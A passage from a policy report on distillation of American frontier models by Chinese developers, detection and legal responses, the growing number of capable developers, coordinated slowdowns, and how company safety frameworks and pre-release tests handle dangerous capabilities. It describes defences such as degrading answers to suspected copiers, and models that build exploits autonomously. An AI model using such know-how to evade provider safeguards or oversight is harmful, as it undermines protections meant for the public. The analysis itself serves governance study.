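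At least one supposed copy has also done better than its teacher. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which people had accused of being a distilled Claude Opus 4.6, on ten scenarios based on security flaws that Lebovic's team had found. One of these flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so no developer could have trained on the answers. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, and so did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged copy. An earlier large Qwen model had done badly on the same test despite good public scores. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better than GLM 5.1.

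The test had only ten scenarios, and any refusal by Opus 4.6 would have lowered its score because only a working exploit counts. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a copy must be inferior. It doesn't show how good GLM 5.1 would have been without Claude, or whether Zhipu copied Claude at all.

### How many months are at stake?

Suppose copying lets a follower reach a capability with m times less compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of g each year. A follower that loses its teacher and can't get more chips has to wait for methods to improve enough to make up the difference:

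delay = ln m / ln g (in years)

Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold annual gain suits this purpose because they excluded distilled models. If the follower's compute budget also triples every year, g becomes 6 × 3 = 18.

| Compute saved by copying (m) | Delay with a fixed budget | Delay if the budget triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 2.9 months |
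| 3 times | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |

Followers lag by about four months on average on general benchmarks, and the two sides disagree over whether a complete block on copying would add a few weeks or roughly double that lag. Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving fits the lower rows. But that guess is about what distillation can save in general, and a follower that does its own reinforcement learning and has other teacher models would lose less if one supplier cut it off. No real measure blocks all copying, so these figures are upper limits for each assumed saving.

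### What would settle the argument?

If followers are weak at the skills that safeguards block in frontier models, that is one sign that they depend on copying. The Decoder suggests that this explains Kimi K3's poor results on browser exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain plenty of general programming but very little exploit writing. The test institutes tested the American models with the safeguards off, so they measured skills that a developer training on those models' answers could hardly have seen.

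That is a plausible reading of K3, but a later model doesn't fit the pattern. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report says that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Zhipu can't easily have collected Mythos Preview's answers in bulk, because access to that model was restricted. Zhipu may have learned from another strong model, since the federal agencies accuse it of copying billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Even so, it reached that level within about five months.

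A cleaner test would compare followers before and after they lose access to the models they copy. Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026. If followers depend heavily on copying, their models whose training began after that should fall further behind on agentic work, where they copied most, than on skills they could learn elsewhere. Testers would need private tasks, because tuning for public benchmarks could hide the difference. They would also need to know that the followers had lost access and had not switched to copying OpenAI's or Google's models.

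The most direct evidence would come from the followers' training records, or from an experiment that trains one base model twice, with and without a frontier model's answers, and then gives both versions the same reinforcement learning. A well-funded American laboratory could run that experiment on its own models. Until somebody does, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, has the fairest summary of the public record, which is that copying is clearly valuable to these companies but nobody has shown how central it is to any of them.

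### What providers can do, and what it costs their customers

Identity checks are the simplest defence. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent customers used those routes most. The same routes serve people who can't easily produce a company registration or a long payment history. A week's delay hurts a student or a two-person firm more than it hurts a well-funded follower.

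Providers also look for signs of copying in their traffic, such as very large volumes of repetitive requests focused on a few valuable skills, and accounts that seem to act together. Copying is hard to identify because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, each known method also has harmless uses. Companies routinely ask a model to grade thousands of answers or to show its working.

Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers, because copyists are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copyists. A detector that catches 90% of the copyists' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 22,500 copyists' accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so more than four out of five flagged accounts would be honest. Staff can review flagged accounts by hand before closing any, but that takes time and means reading more of the customers' work.

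The three federal agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Anthropic is developing safeguards with a similar purpose and says they should not affect legitimate customers. Altering answers is the most troubling measure for anyone wrongly suspected, because they may never find out that their answers were degraded and may build software or research on them. A customer whose account is closed can at least complain or go to a competitor.

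Hiding the model's reasoning probably does more to prevent copying, given how much DeepSeek's small models gained from R1's full reasoning. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Hiding reasoning also makes it harder for people to check how a model reached an answer, and for academics to repeat work like that of Muennighoff and colleagues, who built their inexpensive s1 model on Gemini's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October defences include "preserved thinking", which stops users from modifying the conversation history. That could also interfere with software that shortens or corrects old messages for ordinary reasons.

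Sharing signals of copying would help providers, since a follower that one company bans can move to another. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Companies also coordinate to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that they hold back because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other. American regulators addressed a similar worry in 2014 by stating that ordinary sharing of cybersecurity information was not an antitrust problem, and Congress wrote a protection into law the next year. A similar statement on distillation would take little effort. It would need limits on what companies may share about their customers, or a customer banned by mistake at one provider could end up banned by all of them.

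A developer could also stop selling direct access to its best models and offer them only inside its own products. Lambert doubted in February that any leading company would do this, because so many customers build on that access. The restriction also wouldn't stop all copying, since the federal agencies list Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, among the sources MiniMax copied from. Keeping a model entirely in-house would stop the copying, but customers couldn't use the model at all.

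Together, these measures can make copying more expensive and less reliable. Lambert thinks preventing it altogether is close to impossible, and that limiting chip sales would do far more. Toner warns against focusing on distillation so much that other kinds of theft are neglected. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training material to leading American developers.

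### American law and enforcement

Frontier developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they buy, so unauthorised distillation is at least a breach of contract. But a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. American developers also make awkward plaintiffs because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes, authors, artists and news organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission.

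The government has so far focused on helping companies defend themselves. In its April memorandum, the White House promised to share intelligence, help companies coordinate, develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Lawfare found this list underwhelming. On 5 June, the president told agencies in a memorandum to work with companies on protecting their models, and the September advisory included advice on detection.

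A tougher proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, and the resellers that supply them with accounts. A public list would name them. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to a company, and the president could freeze their property. The executive branch would also have to assess how much each company relies on distillation, because the public debate lacks that evidence.

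The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. According to Zhou, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. The House committees' November report again recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction.

Zhipu's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List achieves little by itself. Zhipu is already on the list, yet it released what the US standards agency, NIST, called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. If the federal agencies are right, it also kept copying American models until at least mid-2026. The list restricts exports to Zhipu, but it doesn't stop a reseller from opening accounts or a customer from downloading the finished model. Just Security also cites research on how other Chinese developers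 pick up extracted capabilities second-hand, from open weights and published methods. Penalties on named companies can't easily prevent this.

Freezing a company's property would hurt more, including in the United States. American cloud providers would have to screen customers and cut ties with listed companies. Firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would have to work out whether they could keep using them. The House committees looked into three such firms, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Just Security's author wants transition periods and exemptions for cases like these.

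### Should American open-weight developers be allowed to copy?

Not all of the American industry wants a crackdown. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with the latter through narrow legal and commercial rules. Several of them profit from open models. Two and a half weeks later, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and emphasised that it had used distillation throughout training.

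The ban on training competing models also applies to American open-weight developers. Lambert recalls academics and small developers worrying about it in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded because nobody took action against them. An established company with lawyers is more likely to obey the terms than a follower using false accounts, so the ban may restrain American open-weight developers more than the Chinese ones it is now aimed at.

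Closed developers could permit American open-weight developers to copy their models, or Congress could require them to. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and licensed copying might help to produce one. The provider would know its customer, could leave hazardous subjects out of the answers it sold, and could insist on tests before the new model's release. But it would also be training a competitor, so few providers are likely to volunteer. Once the new model's weights were public, anyone could train other models on its answers, including the companies that the closed developers are trying to keep out.

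## Why does the number of capable developers matter?

Even if frontier developers could stop all copying, training would keep getting cheaper, so each year more organisations could afford to develop any given capability. This matters even if today's leaders stay ahead and behave well, because one careless developer may be enough to make a dangerous capability available to everyone.

### Two effects of cheaper training

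Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of the same gains in efficiency. Under the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance each year, which helps the biggest spenders too. If fₜ(i) is the performance that an investment of i dollars buys in year t, then

fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i)

for every budget i. A developer can therefore reach last year's performance with a smaller budget.

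They illustrate this with three groups: large investors, well-funded companies that don't try to advance the frontier, and individuals or academics who can afford very little computing. The large investors reach a given capability first. Efficiency gains then allow the second group, and eventually the third, to reach it too. By that time the large investors have moved on to capabilities nobody else has.

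A rough estimate of the delay needs only the ratio of budgets, r, and the yearly gain in efficiency, g. If all developers have the same methods, a developer that spends r times less than the leader trails by

lag = ln r / ln g (in years)

At Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual gain, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 15 months behind, and one with a hundredth is 31 months behind. The lag stays the same as long as the ratio of budgets does, but the smaller developer still eventually reaches any given level of capability.

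Real followers are closer than this formula suggests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, which by the formula would put Zhipu at least 15 months behind, but AISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Total compute spending is a poor measure of training budgets because it includes the cost of serving customers. But followers also benefit from distillation and other developers' open weights, which the formula leaves out.

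Leaders keep their advantage most easily where further improvements in performance remain valuable. In trading or litigation, for example, whoever has a slightly better model may win most of the rewards. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have historically raised their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. If the leader's spending advantage doubled every year, the lag would grow by 4.6 months each year under the formula.

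Leading developers lose their advantage where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement adds little and smaller developers can catch up. The type of efficiency gain also matters. In an essay written soon after R1's release, Epoch AI argued that distillation mostly produces an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, whereas the design changes in DeepSeek's V3 should also improve the largest models. Leading developers can adopt such design changes and pull ahead again.

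A developer's lead helps more against competitors than against attackers. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network only needs a model good enough to do it, even if Anthropic has a better one. Defenders can use the better model, but it may not help them enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that cannot find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

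Some dangerous capabilities may not require a large investor. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. If a biological design tool trained with that much computation turned out to be dangerous, many organisations could have built it from the start.

### Who wants the capability, and what it costs to stop them

Many organisations that could afford a dangerous capability have no use for it, so Sytsma's economic model for RAND includes demand as well as cost. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, and more actors find it worth acquiring as the cost falls. A government or group of governments that controls the capability will tolerate some of these actors having it and try to stop the rest. Its enforcement burden grows with the number of actors it has to stop, and the controls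 fail if that burden exceeds what it can sustain. Falling costs can therefore weaken the controls even if the policy stays the same.

Suppose 30 organisations want a capability at its current cost, and a government is content for five of them to have it, so it must restrain the other 25. If the cost falls until 180 organisations want the capability, the government must restrain 175. If restraining each organisation costs $1 million a year, the total rises from $25 million to $175 million a year. The total would grow more slowly if a few chip suppliers or cloud companies could do much of the checking. For example, if it grew with the square root of the number of organisations restrained, it would rise from $25 million to only about $66 million a year.

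Sytsma finds that failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Measures that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls, mainly deter actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost. With costs falling sixfold a year, a measure that doubles the cost delays such an actor by 4.6 months. A state that values the capability at a hundred times its cost will pay the doubled price.

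### From five developers to 180

How fast the number of capable developers grows depends on how many organisations have budgets of each size. Suppose budgets follow a power law with an exponent of 1, which means that the number of organisations able to spend at least c dollars is

N(c) = k / c

where k is a constant. A sixfold fall in cost then makes the capability affordable to six times as many organisations. Suppose also that each capable developer has a 2% chance each year of releasing the capability without safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N developers does so is

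P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ᴺ

| | Capable developers | Chance of at least one unsafe release that year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 10% |
| After one year | 30 | 45% |
| After two years | 180 | 97% |

The risk in this example rises only because more developers could make a bad decision, not because any of them becomes less careful. With 180 developers, the risk would return to 10% only if each cut its own chance of making a bad decision from 2% to less than 0.06%.

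The risk can grow with the number of developers even if none of them is reckless or malicious. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do good. All of them may mean well, but their judgements contain errors, and the action goes ahead if just one of them approves. The more people there are, the more the most optimistic of them is likely to overestimate the action's benefits.

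The 2% in the example could come from honest mistakes of this kind. Suppose publishing a model's weights would do net harm equal to twice the standard deviation of the errors in developers' estimates. Each developer then has a 2.3% chance of concluding that publication would be beneficial. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 11% with five developers, 50% with 30 and 98% with 180.

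As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own view, for example by talking it over, voting or deferring to someone. Five companies that know one another could do this, but it would be much harder for 180 developers, some of them unknown to the others.

### How far to trust the example

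The developers' decisions are unlikely to be independent. They read the same research, watch one another and often answer to the same regulators, so they may all be cautious at the same time. Suppose that in half of all years nobody would release the capability, and in the other half each developer has a 4% chance of doing so. Each developer's average chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one release becomes 9% with five developers, 35% with 30 and 50% with 180. Compared with independent decisions, this correlation makes little difference to the risk with five developers but almost halves it with 180.

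Some developers are more likely than others to release a dangerous model. A newcomer may have less of a reputation to lose than OpenAI and fewer staff to test its models, but a bank that trains a model for its own use may never release anything. The most important difference is that some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish weights as part of their business. If one of the first five developers would publish whatever it built, the risk of a dangerous release is close to 100% from the start, and another 175 developers hardly add to it.

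Costs that hardly fall, such as engineers' pay, would slow the growth in the number of capable developers. The next table assumes an initial training cost of $100 million plus another expense that never falls. The maximum is the number of developers that could afford the capability if training were free.

| Expense that never falls | Developers now | After one year | After two years | Maximum | Risk of a release in the year after that (2% each) |
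|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30 | 180 | None | 97% |
| $2 million | 5 | 27 | 107 | 255 | 88% |
| $20 million | 5 | 16 | 26 | 30 | 41% |

A team costing $2 million would barely change the result in the first two years, but one costing $20 million would keep the number of developers at 30 or below. The power law is also a guess. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1, and no fixed cost, the number of developers would grow from five to 12 after one year and 30 after two. The percentages are therefore unreliable, but the risk rises in every version.

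One open release can serve everybody, which is the example's biggest omission. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, so people who could never have trained K3 can run it on suitable machines. For general capabilities, how soon a developer publishes a replica therefore matters more than how many developers could build one. The number of capable developers matters more for capabilities that even open-weight developers try to hold back, such as the exploit-writing skill that Moonshot partly removed from K3.1 Pro.

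Nobody can reverse such a release, so the risk also builds up over time. Even if the number of developers stayed at five, and each had a 2% chance of such a release every year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one within ten years.

### What if the leaders slow down together?

Some people at the leading companies now want to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm this. Amodei's plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,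 rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for legislation that includes speed limits on using AI to build its successors.

An agreement is easier to reach and keep with few parties. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the first phase of a slowdown needs only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 86% for three parties but only 21% for 30. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with historical arms control and warns that cheaper replication increases the number of actors who have to coordinate. It adds that AI has no close substitute, so anyone who holds back risks falling behind.

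A slowdown among the leaders would limit the performance effect, because they would stop turning every gain in efficiency into a more capable model. It would not directly limit the access effect, so in the earlier example the five developers would still become 30 within a year even if the original five paused. Pilz and colleagues argue that even if the leading developers recognised the danger of a model that nobody could control and refused to deploy it, the ability to build one would keep spreading.

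The effect of a pause depends on how much followers rely on the leaders. Suppose the leaders would normally reach a new hacking capability in January, and an open-weight follower would match it in July. If the leaders pause for three months, they reach it in April. A fully independent follower still reaches it in July, so defenders have three months instead of six to prepare with the leaders' model. A follower that depends entirely on the leaders' progress reaches it in October, so defenders still have six months.

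tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the debate should therefore be about how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones (domestic chips, talent and data) and ones derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models.

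Suppose followers trail the leaders by L months and make a fraction h of their progress independently. If the leaders stopped completely and cut off everything followers get from them, the followers would catch up after L / h months. With a six-month lag, catching up would take six months if all their progress is independent, a year if half is, and two years if a quarter is.

A pause alone would not delay the spread of existing capabilities. Followers could keep copying the American models already on sale, so they might still catch up in about six months and slow down only once they had no stronger model to learn from. The leaders would also have to restrict copying and theft. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it plausibly matters a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

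Nobody has a good estimate of h. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Chinese organisations use American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This is evidence that the practice continues, but it doesn't show how much progress comes from it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, argues, much as Lambert does, that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. If so, h could be fairly high. It may also be rising, because a follower needs American models less when its own can help with research. CNAS notes that MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

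A short slowdown seems unlikely to erase the United States' lead, even if h is 1. Abu Baker suggests that the country could slow down for a month and stay ahead. A reply to that post points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in late October, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed on 23 April. A complete one-month pause would use up about a sixth of that six-month lead. On the index that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind at launch, so the same pause would use up nearly half of the lead.

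*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, bases its case for a longer slowdown on computing power instead of the current lead. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute over China at about nine to one. A leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. American companies could then give up part of their lead to work on safety and still keep pace using a fraction of their machines. Parrack also thinks slowing down may sacrifice little, since safety failures have already forced OpenAI into pauses and a cancelled release, and that companies could use the time to protect models from theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" without that protection.

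If export controls hold, the United States could probably use its compute advantage to recover from a slowdown. That advantage offers less protection against the spread of a dangerous capability. If a follower caught up during a long pause, it might reach the next dangerous capability first and could publish the weights immediately. American companies might overtake it again within months, but they could not take the model back from everyone who had downloaded it.

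## What do pre-release tests achieve when many can build the same model?

A follower about to publish a model's weights might stop if a test showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. But the follower has to run the test and act on the result, and both steps require a developer who is known and willing.

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical of how companies connect tests to decisions. It defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for each of the areas it covers, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automatically carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

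Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels they chose in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. An internal safety group reviews the results and can ask for a deeper study. OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model at the High level, and has to stop developing a model at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards are needed.

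*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes such policies as sets of if-then rules. If a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of protection has to reach another. A developer that can't reach that level of protection should pause.

OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company concluded Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. After more tests, it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

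Only OpenAI could have done this. It held the model, so outsiders needed its permission to run tests, and they could not stop the training run. A developer that kept its work secret, or preferred not to know what tests would show, would have continued training.

### Developers who do not test, or test too late

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that had published such a policy by late 2025. None is Chinese, so the list leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, which develop the leading open-weight models. Zhipu has since helped Concordia AI write a risk framework. Developers can also test without publishing a policy, as Moonshot did when it measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

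Having a policy doesn't guarantee much either. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company may do more or less in practice.

Government institutes can fill part of the gap. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but neither could order Moonshot to delay the release. AISI's July results covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could already download. Defenders can still learn from a late test what attackers now have, but the test can't lead to a delay or to a safeguard that the developer runs.

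### A result applies to one company's model

OpenAI's finding about Astra led to safeguards on Astra, but it placed no duty on a later developer whose model had the same skill. That developer might not test for the skill, because each company chooses which dangers to list. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

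Google DeepMind acknowledges that some protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

### Models that improve after the test

OpenAI treats any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and instructions. In the s1 project, Muennighoff and colleagues cheaply doubled a published model's AIME score, a gain that a test before the model's release would not have revealed.

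*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that they lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. When that happens, the developer of a closed model can test it again and tighten the safeguards, while the developer of an open-weight model can warn people but can't withdraw the copies.

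Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to anticipate what other people will do to it. OpenAI would fine-tune a model during testing if it planned to release the weights. Fine-tuning makes the test more realistic, but it covers only the methods and data that the testers think of. For instance, someone could train K3.1 Pro on security data again to try to restore the hacking skill that Moonshot reduced.

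OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High level, unless it has reason to think the new model is much more capable. This is sensible for a company that watches its own models closely, but followers also add skills by distillation and fine-tuning, and many of them have nobody assigned to look for signs that a model has become much more capable.

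### When a rival has already released the capability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written down how a less careful rival could affect their own decisions.

| Company | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer |
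| Anthropic | AI systems across the industry pose a high level of risk | Go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little | It must publish a comparison with competitors; its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if this argument plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Other public models are similarly capable and have few protections | Treat the added risk of its own release as low | None specific to this argument |

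OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires, but the company promises to keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This sets a meaningful minimum if the other developer is a closed company with good filters, but almost any safeguard is more protective than published weights that anyone can run without filters. In that case, the level of safeguards would depend mainly on OpenAI's own judgement of whether the overall risk had risen. The clause dates from April 2025 and may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

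Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions. It reasons that if other models are as capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also considers how well its own protections work and how widely it plans to release the model. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the framework improves on the previous version but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

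Anthropic has changed its position the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its original policy was to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier warning that careful developers might keep such commitments "while irresponsible actors rush forward with dangerous AI".

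Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate AI research in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor close to having one can make a strong case for safety, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Cheaper replication makes both situations rarer, because a single competitor close behind rules out the first and, if it is careless, the second too. With many developers, most likely some will be careful and some won't, and in that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. But it plans to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do.

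### Is the marginal-risk argument sound?

All three clauses rely on the idea that a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. This depends on how many people can actually use the alternative. If N people want to misuse a capability, a company's safeguards stop a fraction s of those who try, and a fraction u can use an unguarded replica instead, the safeguards prevent

s × (1 − u) × N

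people from succeeding. With 1,000 such people and safeguards that stop 95%, the company prevents 950 if there is no replica. It still prevents 570 if 40% can use the replica, and about 48 if 95% can. A large open-weight model that needs two rented servers is out of reach for some people, so its release doesn't by itself make a closed company's safeguards pointless.

The company also has to confirm that the replica has the dangerous capability. A company that relied on Kimi K3's general scores might have relaxed its cyber safeguards too soon. Outside tests of open-weight models are useful for this, even after release.

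If the replica is equally capable and widely usable, the argument is sound for one company but can still lead to a bad result for all of them. Each company compares itself with the least careful developer, and its decision then becomes part of what the others compare themselves with. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows that process but doesn't prevent it.

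OpenAI guards against one version of the problem by judging biological risk based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. If it used today's tools as the baseline, a dangerous skill would stop counting as dangerous as soon as a free model offered it.

### Who has to test?

The EU and California laws use training compute to decide which developers have the strictest duties. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the rules will apply. Compute is less useful for predicting what the finished model can do.

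A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks, even if it publishes the weights. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

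California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that relaxed its safeguards under its framework's competitor clause would presumably still be complying.

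DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is 40% of the EU threshold and 4% of California's. Frontier models can also fall below California's threshold. Some of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan disclosed as using under 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier. Anthropic tests its models under its own policy, but SB 53 would not apply to a developer that trained only models below the threshold.

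Thresholds also become less useful as training gets more efficient. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after 15 months and 4 × 10²⁴, the amount estimated for R1, after 22 months.

The EU's rule on modified models leaves a similar gap. Suppose another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. By DeepSeek's figures, that step took about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3, while the higher compute estimate for R1 implies about 20%. Both are well below the rule's threshold of one third, so the company would not have taken on a provider's duties for the new model, even though its work doubled V3's AIME score.

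### Why not lower the threshold?

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) shows why regulators can't close the gap just by setting a lower threshold. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much computing power campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes would need using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, basing the scale of each campaign on a real case.

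Most of the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten old Nvidia V100 data-centre chips would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Work such as transcribing customer service calls or predicting protein structures took more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also restrict hospitals, universities and many ordinary businesses.

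Most of the harms Puri studied are much smaller than those in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Puri's simulations also measure how much computing a campaign needs, on the assumption that a small model would do the work well enough. Puri cites experiments that support this assumption for some tasks. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The paper makes a good case that compute rules miss everyday fraud and manipulation, but it doesn't show that small models can help anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack.

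### Other ways to choose

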